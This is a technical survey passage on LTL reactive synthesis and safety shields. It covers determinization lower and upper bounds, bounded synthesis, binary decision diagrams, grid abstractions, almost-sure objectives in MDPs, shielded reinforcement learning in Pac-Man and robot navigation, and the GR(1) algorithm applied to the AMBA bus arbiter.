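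Michel proved the first strong lower bound, of order *N*!, in 1988. His bound is for complementation, which means building an automaton that accepts exactly the words another one rejects. It carries over to determinization because deterministic automata are easy to complement. In 2009, Colcombet and Zdanowski's *A Tight Lower Bound for Determinization of Transition Labeled Büchi Automata* matched Schewe's upper bound exactly. It showed that for every *N* there is a Büchi automaton whose deterministic Rabin equivalents all have at least hist(*N*) states.

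| Result | Number of states | *N* = 4 | *N* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safra, Rabin condition | 12^*N* · *N*^(2*N*) | 1.36 billion | 6.2 × 10^30 |
| Piterman, parity condition | 2*N*^*N* · *N*! | 12,288 | 7.3 × 10^16 |
| Liu and Wang's tighter count for Piterman's automaton | 2*N* · (*N*!)² | 4,608 | 2.6 × 10^14 |
| Schewe, parity condition on transitions | O((*N*!)²) | 329 | 2.4 × 10^12 |
| Schewe, Rabin condition on transitions | hist(*N*) | 305 | 7.6 × 10^10 |
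| Michel, lower bound | of order *N*! | 24 | 3.6 million |
| Colcombet and Zdanowski, lower bound | hist(*N*) | 305 | 7.6 × 10^10 |

The entries for Schewe's automata are exact counts of the trees, with or without the list.

In their proof, Colcombet and Zdanowski construct a game for each possible set in the root. One player repeatedly chooses a history tree, and the opponent answers with a finite piece of the input word. The first player wins by always choosing the tree that Schewe's automaton would have reached, but loses if even one tree is missing from the choices. The first player therefore needs as many memory states as there are trees. A smaller deterministic Rabin automaton would provide a winning strategy with less memory, so no such automaton exists.

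These worst-case automata are unlike anything an engineer would write, because their alphabet has one letter for every possible set of transitions. For *N* = 4, that means 2^32 letters, or 32 propositions. The exact match also requires the input automaton to have accepting transitions. If it has accepting states instead, the lower bound falls to hist(*N* − 1), which is 31 for *N* = 4 and 2.0 billion for *N* = 10. According to Casares (2025), in *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words*, nobody has found equally tight bounds for deterministic automata with the condition on states. A more general condition than parity would not help much either. Schewe and Varghese, in *Determinising Parity Automata*, prove that their translation from nondeterministic to deterministic parity automata is optimal up to a small constant, even compared with automata that use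 the more general Streett condition.

For *N* = 10, the bound fell by twenty orders of magnitude between 1988 and 2009. But all the upper bounds in the table are still 2^O(*N* log *N*), which makes them doubly exponential in the formula's length.

### Synthesis without determinization

Safra's construction had a reputation for being hard to implement, so several groups looked for an alternative. In 2005 Kupferman and Vardi proposed starting, as model checking does, from the Büchi automaton for the negated formula, which accepts the violations. A run of the system is correct if every run of this automaton on it visits the accepting, or "bad", states only finitely often. With this condition, the same states form a universal co-Büchi automaton for the original formula. Its branching causes no problem in a game because every run must meet the condition, so neither player has to guess which run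 to follow.

In the version of the junction example where drivers may give up and turn round, a violation occurs when a car arrives on some road *i* and that road never gets a green light again. The automaton needs an initial state and one bad state per road, so it has 5 states for four roads and 9 for eight. A run enters the bad state of road *i* when a car is waiting there without a green light, stays in that state until the light turns green, and then ends.

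One can solve the game by limiting how often a run visits bad states. Suppose a correct controller has *c* states. Combining it with the automaton gives a graph with at most *c* · *N* nodes. No cycle in this graph contains a bad state, since a run could otherwise repeat that cycle forever. Each run therefore visits bad states at most *c* · *N* times, so if the system can win at all, it can win with at most some fixed number *B* of such visits. A deterministic automaton can check this bound with one counter per state, which stores the largest number of bad visits on any run that ends there. The system loses when a counter exceeds *B*. This is a safety objective, so a single attractor computation is enough to solve the game.

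In the junction, the counter for road *i* records how long its oldest open request has waited. The best schedule gives each of the *k* roads a green in turn, with a red phase in between, so a request waits at most 2*k* − 1 steps. Setting *B* to this bound gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of counters for four roads (*B* = 7) and 16⁸, about 4.3 billion, for eight (*B* = 15). A deterministic automaton that stores the set of open requests and a position in the cyclic order needs 64 states for four roads and 2,048 for eight. Avoiding determinization makes the automaton larger here, although it simplifies the game.

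Antichain methods reduce the number of counter combinations that must be stored. If the controller can win with certain counter values, it can also win with smaller ones, so it is enough to store the largest winning combinations. These form an antichain, a set in which no element lies below another. When all lights in the four-road junction are red, the next greens can come 1, 3, 5 and 7 steps from now, so the controller wins exactly when one counter is at most 7, another at most 5, a third at most 3 and the last at most 1. Of the 4,096 combinations, 2,000 meet this condition, and the 24 orderings of (7, 5, 3, 1) describe them all. For eight roads, 40,320 orderings describe 1.2 billion winning combinations. The antichain still grows as *k*!, where *k* is the number of roads.

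Bounded synthesis, which Schewe and Finkbeiner introduced in 2007, limits the size of the controller instead. In the version Khalimov describes, an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, searches for a controller with *c* states that passes the model-checking test for the automaton. If the solver finds none, the method increases *c* and tries again. For the junction, it succeeds at *c* = 8 with four roads and at *c* = 16 with eight. No smaller controller exists, because one round of the schedule takes 2*k* steps and a controller facing constant input must be in a different state at each step.

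This is a good way to find small controllers, but a shield should permit as many actions as it can, not only those that one controller would choose. The counter game suits this better because every action that leaves the counters in a winning combination is permissible. A larger *B* lets the shield tolerate more delay but makes the game bigger.

None of these methods avoids the worst case, because some specifications have only controllers of doubly exponential size, and *c* and *B* must then grow until such a controller fits. Proving that no controller exists can also require raising them to the theoretical limit, unless a parallel search first finds a winning strategy for the environment. That limit comes from Safra's determinization, which Piterman notes Kupferman and Vardi use to bound the size of the smallest solution. Piterman's smaller automata therefore lowered the bound for their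 method as well.

### Translating the formula directly

Each state of Safra's automaton is a tree of sets of Büchi automaton states, and each of those Büchi states is a set of formulas. Javier Esparza, Jan Křetínský, Salomon Sickert and co-authors developed translations that skip the Büchi automaton and build the deterministic automaton directly from the formula. In the version that Křetínský, Manta and Meggendorfer (2019) describe in *Semantic Labelling and Learning for Parity Game Solving in LTL Synthesis*, a state consists of a master formula and an ordered list of monitors.

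The master formula is the condition that the rest of the run still has to satisfy. If it is G(waiting → F green), a step with a waiting car and no green changes it to G(waiting → F green) ∧ F green, and the next green removes the added F green. This is enough for safety objectives, where the master formula becomes "false" at the moment of violation. Liveness objectives also need a list of monitors, one for each subformula that has to hold infinitely often or may fail only finitely often. A monitor that fails emits a bad priority and moves to the front of the list, and one that succeeds emits a good priority. Priorities count more the further back the monitor is. Monitors that fail only finitely often end up behind all those that keep failing, so their successes outweigh the other monitors' failures.

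For FG *b*, the automaton has a single state. The master formula never changes, and the only monitor, which checks G *b*, fails at every *a* and succeeds at every *b*.

Because of the block language, direct translation is also doubly exponential in the worst case. The general translation that Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert published in 2020 stays within that bound but improves the typical case. The automata are often much smaller, and a tool can generate them state by state while it solves the game, then stop as soon as it finds a winning strategy. In 2019, however, Křetínský and colleagues still called the construction of the game the bottleneck.

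Because the states are formulas, a solver can also estimate which moves are promising. Křetínský and colleagues treat every temporal subformula as an independent variable and compute the fraction of truth assignments that satisfy the whole formula. Strategies that start from this estimate often win without any further improvement. The estimate can be badly wrong, since it assigns 1/4 to G *a* ∧ G ¬*a*, which no run satisfies, but a bad estimate only slows the solver down.

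Safra's construction may not have deserved its reputation. Khalimov mentions that a tool based on it did very well in the 2017 synthesis competition.

### Conditional fairness

An objective can require a lot of computation even when there is nothing to determinize. Suppose the junction's detectors can fail, and road *i* must be green infinitely often if detector *i* works infinitely often. For *k* roads, the specification is the conjunction of the formulas GF works*ᵢ* → GF green*ᵢ*. It has 31 symbols for four roads and 63 for eight, so it is shorter than the junction's original specification.

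A deterministic automaton with one state recognizes this objective if its acceptance condition can be the conjunction itself, which is a Streett condition with *k* pairs, often called strong fairness. All the computation goes into converting this condition into a parity condition.

The cyclic automaton from the original junction doesn't work here because it waits for one road at a time. If the detector on road 2 has failed permanently, the automaton waits there forever, even though the run may be acceptable. It can't skip road 2 either, because the detector may recover.

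The index appearance record solves this with an ordered list of the roads. Whenever a road gets a green, it moves to the front. Positions run from 1 at the front to *k* at the back. A green for the road in position *p* has priority 2*p*, a working detector on that road has priority 2*p* − 1, and a step with neither has priority 0. If several events happen in one step, the step gets the highest of their priorities. For example, the list might be 3, 1, 4, 2 when road 4 gets a green and the detector on road 2 works. These events have priorities 6 and 7, so the step gets priority 7, and the list becomes 4, 3, 1, 2.

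To see why this is correct, let *r* be the number of roads that are green infinitely often. These roads keep moving to the front, so the others eventually stay behind position *r*. The road in position *r* can leave it only by turning green, so priority 2*r* recurs infinitely often. If the detector on one of the other roads works infinitely often, an odd priority of at least 2*r* + 1 also recurs. The highest recurring priority is then odd, so the automaton rejects. If none of those detectors works infinitely often, no priority above 2*r* recurs and the automaton accepts.

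The list has *k*! orderings, so the automaton has 24 states and 9 priorities for four roads, and 40,320 states and 17 priorities for eight. If the priorities were on states, it would also need two pointers into the list, and the size Piterman gives, *k*² · *k*!, would be 384 states for four roads and 2.6 million for eight. No parity automaton for this objective can have fewer than *k*! states. *From Muller to Parity and Rabin Automata* (Casares, Colcombet and colleagues, 2024) presents a transformation that produces the smallest possible result, which for this objective also has *k*! states.

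The general route, through a Büchi automaton, would be far worse. A Büchi automaton for *k* such pairs can need 2^*k* states, which is 16 for four roads, and the bound (1.65*N*)^*N* is then about 5.6 × 10^22. Safra's *Exponential Determinization for ω-Automata with Strong-Fairness Acceptance Condition* (1992) therefore gave a separate construction that determinizes nondeterministic Streett automata directly.

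Combining the automaton with the model can multiply their state counts. With 24 automaton states for four roads and 40,320 for eight, the game has up to 2.4 million and about 73 trillion positions respectively, ignoring whatever the detectors add. For the original objective, the corresponding figures are 400,000 and 14.4 billion.

In this junction, an engineer can avoid the larger automaton by requiring that every road get a green infinitely often, whether or not its detector works. The controller can meet this stronger objective, which needs only the cyclic automaton. This no longer works if a road can turn green only when its detector worked in the red phase just before, and the specification counts only those phases. Suppose the working detectors then alternate between road 1 alone and roads 2 and 3 together. A controller that stores only which road was green last makes the same choice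 between roads 2 and 3 every time, so one of them never gets a green. The controller can avoid this by choosing the road whose last green is longest ago, but it then has to keep the ordered list.

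## 1990 to 2026: combining the automaton with a model of the environment

Once the formula has become a deterministic automaton, the next step is to combine it with the model. The procedure is the same for safety and liveness:

1. Label every position of the model with the propositions that hold there, such as waiting₂ or green₁.
2. Start with the pair (*v*₀, *q*₀), where *v*₀ is the model's initial position and *q*₀ is the automaton's state after reading the label of *v*₀.
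3. For each pair (*v*, *q*) found so far and each edge from *v* to *v*′ in the model, let the automaton read the label of *v*′. Being deterministic, it moves to exactly one state *q*′. Add an edge from (*v*, *q*) to (*v*′, *q*′) with the priority of that transition.
4. Stop when no new pairs appear.

The player who moves at *v* in the model also moves at (*v*, *q*). The procedure generates only the pairs that some play can reach, so there can be far fewer than the bound of *s* · *q*. For the original junction formula with four roads, an automaton that stores the set of open requests and a position in the cyclic order has 64 states, so the bound is 6.4 million pairs. But queues persist in the model, so a request from road *i* is open exactly when cars are waiting there and the light isn't green. The model position therefore determines the set of open requests, and at most 400,000 pairs are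 reachable. For eight roads, the bound is 3.7 trillion pairs, of which at most 14.4 billion are reachable. Generating only reachable pairs achieves this saving without a separate argument about queues, but a tool that builds the whole automaton first still has to build all 2,048 states for eight roads.

### How models grow

A model with *k* Boolean variables has up to 2^*k* positions, which is about a billion for 30 variables and a trillion for 40. The sizes of larger components multiply in the same way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) models an agent and *m* other moving objects on a map with *V* places. Each state consists of the positions of the agent and the objects, and whose turn it is, so there are *V*^(*m*+1) · (*m* + 1) states. With 100 places and four other objects, that is 50 billion.

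Their main example is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. A full model must also record which dots are left, and has about 10^50 states for one maze. A shield that only keeps Pac-Man away from the ghosts can ignore the dots, which leaves about 10^12 states.

This reduction no longer works if the specification also requires Pac-Man to eat every dot eventually, because the model must then track which dots remain. The factor of 10^38 is about 2^126, the number of ways 126 dots can each be present or absent. An engineer could instead require Pac-Man to visit each dot's place infinitely often, in a fixed cyclic order. The automaton then needs one state per dot, and the product has about 10^14 positions. But this requirement is stronger, and it can be met only if Pac-Man can keep returning to every place.

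### Binary decision diagrams

Instead of listing positions one by one, an algorithm can store a set of them as a binary decision diagram, which is a kind of flow chart. Each position is a string of bits, and the chart tests the bits in a fixed order until it reaches "in the set" or "not in the set". It merges identical parts and skips tests that don't affect the result. Randal Bryant made these diagrams practical in 1986, and in 1990 Burch, Clarke and colleagues used them to check models with more than 10^20 states.

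The eight-road junction shows how much these diagrams can compress. Each queue of 0 to 9 cars takes four bits, the phase takes four, the turn one and the automaton's state three, so a position takes 40 bits. Every valid position is winning, so the diagram for the winning region describes all 14.4 billion of them with 28 tests. Three tests per road check that no queue exceeds nine, and four more check that the phase number is at most eight.

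The attractor computation works directly on such diagrams. One operation finds all positions from which a player can force the play into the current set in one move, and its running time depends on the sizes of the diagrams. Algorithms for Büchi and parity objectives use this operation in nested loops, so the technique also works for liveness.

The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of the tests. To check whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, a diagram that alternates between their bits needs 98 nodes, including the two end nodes. A diagram that tests all the bits of the first number before the second needs a separate branch for each value of the first number, which takes 12.9 billion nodes in total. Some functions need exponentially many nodes in every order, and Bryant proved that the middle bit of the product of two numbers is one of them.

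The memory that liveness requires can also be hard to compress. In the example with failing detectors, the automaton stores an ordered list of the eight roads. A diagram that checks whether eight entries form such a list must track which roads have already appeared. It has to distinguish up to 256 cases, still far fewer than the 40,320 possible lists.

### Dividing a continuous system into cells

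A drone's position and speed are real numbers, so its model has infinitely many states. The usual solution is to divide the state space into a grid. A grid with *c* cells in each of *D* dimensions has *c*^*D* cells, so 100 cells in each of four dimensions give 10^8.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, describe how to turn a grid into a game. The controller picks an action, and the opponent picks the next cell from those the action can lead to from some state in the current cell. If the controller can avoid unsafe cells in this game, the real system is safe too. But the opponent is too strong, because at every step it can in effect choose a new state within the cell, which no real trajectory can do.

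In one example from Brorholt and colleagues, a point circles a round obstacle and never touches it. The algorithm marks a cell as unsafe if any state in it leads to a cell already marked unsafe, and with cells of width 1 it eventually marks the whole space. A finer grid might help but has many more cells. Brorholt and colleagues instead describe each state by its angle and its distance from the centre. The distance stays constant as the point circles, so no safe cell in the new grid leads to an unsafe one.

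For a bouncing ball, they replace the height with the mechanical energy, which stays constant in free fall. They keep velocity as the other coordinate because energy and velocity together determine the state. Energy and height would leave open whether the ball is rising or falling, and a grid in those coordinates marks every cell as unsafe. For a pole balanced on a cart, they know of no such constant, so they fit a curve to a rough first shield instead.

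| System | Cells in the original grid | Synthesis time | Cells after the transformation | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 161 s | 27,300 | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 19 min | 650 | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 900 | 0.5 s | 400 | 0.2 s |

These times come from a method that simulates sample states from each cell to find which cells can be reached from it, so the method might miss a transition. For the ball, a method that computes guaranteed bounds took 41 hours on the original grid. With the same energy transformation, the tool in *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) took 5 seconds for a grid of 1,300 cells and could then merge the cells into 79 regions.

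The state of the cart and pole has four dimensions, but the shield only has to keep the pole upright, which depends on the pole's angle and angular velocity. A grid with 30 cells in each of these two dimensions has 900 cells, while a grid with the same resolution in all four would have 810,000. A liveness objective such as "the cart returns to its starting point again and again" would also require the cart's position and velocity.

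Grids also cause a problem specific to liveness. Suppose a drone flies forward 0.1 metres per step, the cells are one metre wide, and the target is five metres away. The real drone arrives after 50 steps. But a drone at the back of a cell is still in that cell one step later, so the opponent in the game can choose at every step to keep the drone in its first cell. The game then contains a play in which the drone flies forward forever and never arrives. Cells of 0.1 metres would fix this, but would require ten times as many cells per dimension, or a thousand times as many in three dimensions. An engineer could also add the assumption that a drone flying forward eventually leaves its cell, but an assumption about infinite runs makes the acceptance condition more complicated.

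A safety objective can sometimes replace the progress requirement. Brorholt and colleagues want the ball to keep bouncing forever, which sounds like liveness. They require only that the ball never reach a state where its height and speed are both almost zero, because a ball that avoids those states keeps bouncing.

### Reasoning about numbers without a grid

Another approach keeps the numbers in the specification. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses formulas in which comparisons such as *x* < 10 replace Boolean propositions. In one example, the environment picks an integer *x* at each step and the system responds with an integer *y*. If *x* < 10, the next *y* must be greater than 9, and if *x* ≥ 10, the current *y* must be at most *x*.

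The method determines which combinations of the comparisons *x* < 10, *y* > 9 and *y* ≤ *x* the system can still make true after each input. If *x* is 9, the system can make either *y* > 9 or *y* ≤ *x* true, but not both or neither. If *x* is 8 or less, it can also make both false by picking a *y* greater than *x* but at most 9. Inputs of 10 or more allow a third set of combinations. The infinitely many integers thus fall into three classes, and an ordinary LTL tool can solve the resulting Boolean problem. In this case the system wins by always answering 10.

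The number of classes depends on the comparisons, not the range of the numbers. It is still huge in the worst case, since three comparisons have 8 combinations of truth values and 256 sets of combinations, and each additional comparison squares the number of sets. A tool can ignore inputs that leave the system more options than some other input. It then treats an *x* of 8 as 9, so the shield remains correct but sometimes blocks a harmless answer.

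Rodríguez and colleagues build two kinds of shield. The first computes the winning region. It interferes less but is slower, and they warn that the computation may not terminate, especially for liveness. The second synthesizes a single controller and lets the agent choose any numbers that make the same comparisons true as the controller's output. This should work for liveness too, because every run then agrees with a controller that satisfies the specification. The agent's freedom depends on the problem. A drone could still choose its exact speed, but at the junction, where all choices are Boolean, the agent would have to copy the controller at every step.

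At runtime, their shields take about 0.16 milliseconds on average across 13 specifications to produce the numbers for one step. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues took 0.56 milliseconds.

Runtime computation can matter more than synthesis time. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used such a shield for an agent that steers past obstacles in a simulated world with continuous coordinates. Synthesis took 2.69 seconds, but calling the shield at every step made the agent 31 to 40 times slower, even though the shield changed only 5 to 11% of the agent's actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore switch the shield off in regions where they have first proved that the agent's own choices are safe. This reduces the slowdown to a factor of 13 to 22, but the proofs take 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent.

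This saving would be unsound for liveness, because an agent could circle in a region forever even if every single decision there is proven safe.

### Random environments

All these games treat the environment as an opponent. If the model is an MDP, the synthesis procedure can instead keep the probabilities and require the agent to satisfy the objective with probability one, which is called an almost-sure objective.

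For safety objectives, the states from which the agent can stay safe forever with probability one are exactly those from which it can stay safe against an opponent. This is because if a crash has any positive probability of happening after finitely many steps, the agent does not avoid it with probability one.

The difference is large for liveness. Suppose a drone has to cross a windy cell, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. If an attempt fails, the wind blows the drone back. If it keeps trying, it eventually gets across with probability 1. In the game, the opponent can blow it back every time, so no shield can guarantee that it gets across.

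The MDP is also easier to solve. The algorithm uses end components. An end component is a set of states with some actions in each, such that these actions never lead out of the set, whatever the random outcome, and the agent can get from every state in the set to every other. Whatever policy the agent follows, the states and actions that recur forever almost surely form an end component. For a parity objective the algorithm therefore works as follows:

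1. For each even priority *p*, remove all actions that can produce a priority above *p*.
2. Find the largest end components of what remains and keep those that contain a transition of priority *p*. An agent that keeps choosing among the component's actions at random almost surely sees that transition infinitely often, and nothing higher.
3. Compute the states from which the agent can almost surely reach one of the components it has kept.

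Every step takes polynomial time, and each additional even priority adds only one more pass, rather than another factor of *n* as in the classical bound for parity games.

The length of the formula matters as much as before. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) proved that the problem for LTL formulas and MDPs is complete for doubly exponential time. Randomness doesn't remove the need for memory, as the car park with *n*-bit codes shows. If cars arrive at random, every set of recorded codes occurs with positive probability, and a controller that confuses two sets will sometimes open the barrier for the wrong car. A correct controller therefore still needs 2^(2^*n*) memory states.

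The almost-sure guarantee is weaker in two ways. First, it sets no limit on the waiting time. It depends only on which outcomes are possible, so the engineer doesn't need exact probabilities. A drone that gets across with probability 0.1 per attempt needs ten attempts on average, and one with probability 0.000001 needs a million, but both satisfy the objective almost surely. Second, the guarantee doesn't hold if the environment doesn't behave randomly. A second drone that has learned to block the first may do so every time, even if in the model its chance of being in the way is only one half.

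### Automata that guess once

Randomness also allows a simpler automaton. A limit-deterministic automaton is a Büchi automaton with two parts. All accepting transitions are in the second part, which is deterministic and has no transitions back to the first. In the version for MDPs, the first part is also deterministic, apart from the jump to the second. The two-state automaton for FG *b*, "eventually always *b*", already has this form. State 0 is the first part, state 1 is the second, and the only nondeterministic choice is when to move from state 0 to state 1.

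In the product with an MDP, the jump becomes an extra action for the agent. The agent knows the model and almost surely reaches an end component in which it can stay, so it can delay the jump until it is there and knows what will keep happening.

Tracking sets of states turns a Büchi automaton with *N* states into this form. The first part is the subset construction. The jump selects one state from the current set. The second part stores two sets, the states reachable from the selected state and the subset of these that some run has reached through an accepting transition since the last reset. The resulting automaton has at most 2^*N* + 3^*N* states, or 60,073 for *N* = 10, compared with 76 billion for Schewe's deterministic Rabin automaton. Its Büchi condition also needs only two priorities. The result of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis implies that the worst case for LTL formulas remains doubly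 exponential.

Such an automaton can fail against an opponent for the same reason as other nondeterministic automata. If the objective is "cars arrive infinitely often, or from some point on none arrives" and the automaton has a separate jump for each half, the opponent can make either jump wrong by deciding afterwards whether cars keep arriving. In an MDP where the road has a 1% chance per step of closing for good, the agent can wait until it closes and then take the jump for the second half.

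### How safety shields reached larger models

Even 10^12 states are too many to analyse at once, so Jansen and colleagues divided the Pac-Man problem further. They first learned from observation how the ghosts tend to move. Then, for each possible action in every state where Pac-Man has to decide, they computed the smallest probability of being caught within the next ten steps. The shield permits an action if its risk isn't too far above the lowest available. With the parameter *δ* set to 0.5, for example, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one.

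The ten-step limit makes the problem smaller, because each decision can be analysed separately and ghosts too far away to matter can be ignored. Jansen and colleagues also analyse each ghost on its own and combine the risks afterwards. This can underestimate the danger, since the best escape from one ghost may lead to another. Each individual model has about a million states.

| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking runs | Time on one processor core | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
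|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 s | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 s | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 s | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 s | 0% | 0% |

The win rates are from training. In the largest maze the shield raised the average score but not the number of wins. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, ten steps are too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded.

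*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describe how to avoid computing the whole shield in advance. Many agents don't have to decide at every step. A robot in a long corridor has no choice until the next crossing. The shield uses this time to compute the risk of each action at the next decision, and it only analyses decisions that the agent reaches. This suits large or changing environments. Other agents keep moving in the meantime, so the shield has to consider every position they could have reached by the time the agent decides.

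Dividing the problem by object doesn't carry over to liveness. A drone's battery may be enough to patrol the north gate forever, or the south gate forever, but not both. Separate analyses would show that each objective is achievable from the same position, but checking the combined objective requires the full product.

### Why a fixed lookahead cannot certify progress

A shield with a limited horizon also can't detect violations of a liveness property, because no finite run violates one. If the light at the junction stays red for all *h* steps that the shield examines, it could still turn green later, however large *h* is. Checking whether a green light is possible within the horizon doesn't help, because it remains possible even if the controller shows red forever.

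Shields that limit risk have a similar weakness. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the probability of failure within four steps must stay below 10%, and a policy meets this limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. The shield permits the action whenever the agent could still meet the limit by behaving carefully afterwards. The shield starts this calculation afresh at each step, so the agent may take the action repeatedly and exceed the limit.

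A shield could instead enforce a deadline that doesn't reset, such as a green light within ten steps of each request. But as in the counter game, it must then store a counter for every open request, and the deadline can't be shorter than the best schedule allows (15 steps for eight roads).

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) tests a different bounded rule on a simulated robot with 30 continuous inputs, 23 of them distance readings. Splitting each input into just two ranges would produce a grid of about a billion cells, so the paper uses formulas with numerical comparisons instead. Before deployment, a solver checks that the shield can find a permitted action in every state.

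With a shield that only prevented collisions, the robot often moved back and forth until time ran out. Kim and colleagues then added a rule against repeating an action in the same place within a fixed number of steps. For an agent without access to its distance sensors, the results were:

| Shield | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 78% |
| Collisions only | 40% | 0% |
| Collisions and repetition | 47% | 1% |
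| The same, choosing the safe action closest to the agent's own | 69% | 1% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to gaps between the distance sensors. The rule against repetition raised the success rate for their two fully trained agents from 87% to 90%.

The rule helps the robot arrive but doesn't guarantee it, because it still allows loops longer than the memory. Lengthening the memory eventually leaves the robot with no permitted action. With a memory of 100 steps and a fine division of the actions, the robot never ran out of permitted actions in 500 test runs, but the solver found that it could.

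A short lookahead doesn't measure how far each position is from the next progress. In a finite game, the round in which the attractor computation added a position provides this measure. A shield that stores these numbers only has to look one step ahead and check that the number falls often enough. But the numbers come from an analysis of the whole game, far beyond any short horizon. An engineer can write them down without any search for the junction, where the distance depends only on the current phase and whose turn it is in the cyclic order, but for a maze with four ghosts they must be computed.

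## 2006 to 2012: GR(1), a fragment that avoids general determinization

In 2006 Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar published an algorithm that computes such distances to the next progress for a class of LTL objectives. It needs no general determinization because the engineer writes the specification in a restricted form called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1).

### The form of a specification

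A GR(1) specification describes a game in which, in each round, the environment sets the inputs and the system then sets the outputs. Both sides have an initial condition, transition rules that relate the current values to the next ones, and conditions that must recur. The environment's recurring conditions *p*₁, *p*₂, … are assumptions and the system's conditions *q*₁, *q*₂, … are guarantees. The liveness part of the specification is a single implication:

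(GF *p*₁ ∧ GF *p*₂ ∧ …) → (GF *q*₁ ∧ GF *q*₂ ∧ …)

The junction needs no assumptions as it stands, so suppose that a turning car can get stuck in the middle and can leave only during a red phase. The input "clear" is true when no car is stuck, and the lights may change from red to green only when "clear" is true.

| Part | Environment | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | queues empty, junction clear | red |
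| Transition rules | cars arrive and leave as before; ¬clear ∧ ¬red → X ¬clear | green*ᵢ* → X(green*ᵢ* ∨ red); red ∧ X green*ᵢ* → X clear |
| Recurring conditions | GF clear | GF(¬waiting*ᵢ* ∨ green*ᵢ*) for each road *i* |

Without the assumption GF clear, no controller could meet the guarantees, because the environment could leave a car stuck forever.

### Three nested fixpoints

The algorithm's basic operation finds the positions from which the system can force the play into a given set in one move. Attractor computations on binary decision diagrams use the same operation, and each use counts as one symbolic step. The algorithm repeats the operation in three nested loops, each of which runs until its set stops changing (a fixpoint).

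1. The inner loop takes one assumption *p* and a set of target positions. It finds the positions from which the system can either reach the target or keep the play forever in positions where *p* is false. It starts with a large set and removes positions that fail this test.
2. The middle loop takes one guarantee *q* and works in rounds, much like an attractor computation. In round 1, the target consists of the positions where *q* holds and from which the system can go on to the next guarantee. In each later round, the target also includes the positions from which the system can force the play into an earlier round in one move. Each round runs the inner loop once per assumption and collects the results.
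3. The outer loop starts with all positions and runs the middle loop for each guarantee in turn. It removes the positions that the middle loop didn't reach. This can spoil the targets of other guarantees, so the loop repeats until nothing more disappears. The remaining positions are the winning region.

For the guarantee of road 2, round 1 contains every position where road 2 is empty or green, or where a car is stuck. When a car is stuck, the controller can switch to red and wait. If the car never leaves, the assumption is false, and if it does leave, the controller gives road 2 a green light. Round 2 adds the positions where the junction is clear and all lights are red, and round 3 adds those where it is clear and another road has green. The three rounds cover every position, so the outer loop removes nothing. The computation takes about 16 symbolic steps per road, or 128 for eight roads.

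The result can be turned into a controller by storing only the rounds and a counter for the next guarantee. Until the play reaches that guarantee, the controller never moves to a later round. If its current move depends on an assumption failing and the assumption comes true instead, the controller can move to an earlier round. There are finitely many rounds, so if all assumptions keep recurring, the play reaches the guarantee. The counter then advances to the next guarantee in a fixed cyclic order.

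### Polynomial in the states, exponential in the variables

The 2006 algorithm can run in O(*a* · *g* · *N*²) symbolic steps, where *a* is the number of assumptions, *g* is the number of guarantees, and *N* is the number of possible assignments to all the variables. It has three nested loops, each of which might run *N* times, but a technique from 1994 lets the inner loops continue from earlier results instead of starting again. The tool paper *Anzu* (2007) gives a bound of order *N*³, which Bloem and colleagues later corrected. An algorithm that lists positions one by one takes O(*a* · *g* · *N* · *T*) time, where *T* is the number of transitions.

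Both bounds are polynomial in *N*, but *v* Boolean variables have *N* = 2^*v* assignments, so each additional variable quadruples *N*². The four-road junction needs 20 bits (16 for the queues, three for the phase and one for "clear"), so *N* is about a million and *N*² about 10^12. Eight roads need 37 bits, which makes *N*² about 1.9 × 10^22.

No algorithm can remove this exponential in general, because even safety objectives have it when a short set of rules describes the game. GR(1) removes the second exponential, which comes from determinization. The bound is also a poor guide to the actual running time. For example, the eight-road junction needs 128 symbolic steps rather than 10^22.

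### The AMBA bus

The main test case was an arbiter for ARM's AMBA AHB, a bus that connects processor cores, memory and other devices on a chip. Up to 16 devices, called masters, can request the bus. The fairness guarantee for master *i* is GF(¬request*ᵢ* ∨ owner = *i*), which has the same form as the junction's guarantee for road *i*. One assumption is that the device at the other end of a transfer is ready infinitely often, since otherwise the transfer could block the bus forever.

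Synthesis took Bloem and colleagues a few seconds for 2 masters, about an hour and a half for 10, and 21 hours for 12. Each master adds three Boolean signals (a request, a lock request and a grant), so going from 2 to 10 masters multiplies *N*² by about 2.8 × 10^14. The measured time rose by a factor of roughly a thousand, far less than the bound's increase, but 21 hours is still long for only 12 masters.

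The program spent only a small fraction of its time computing the winning region and most of it constructing the strategy, particularly reordering the decision diagrams to keep them small. A shield that only blocks moves out of the winning region does not need the strategy, but a shield that guarantees progress needs at least the rounds in addition to the winning region.

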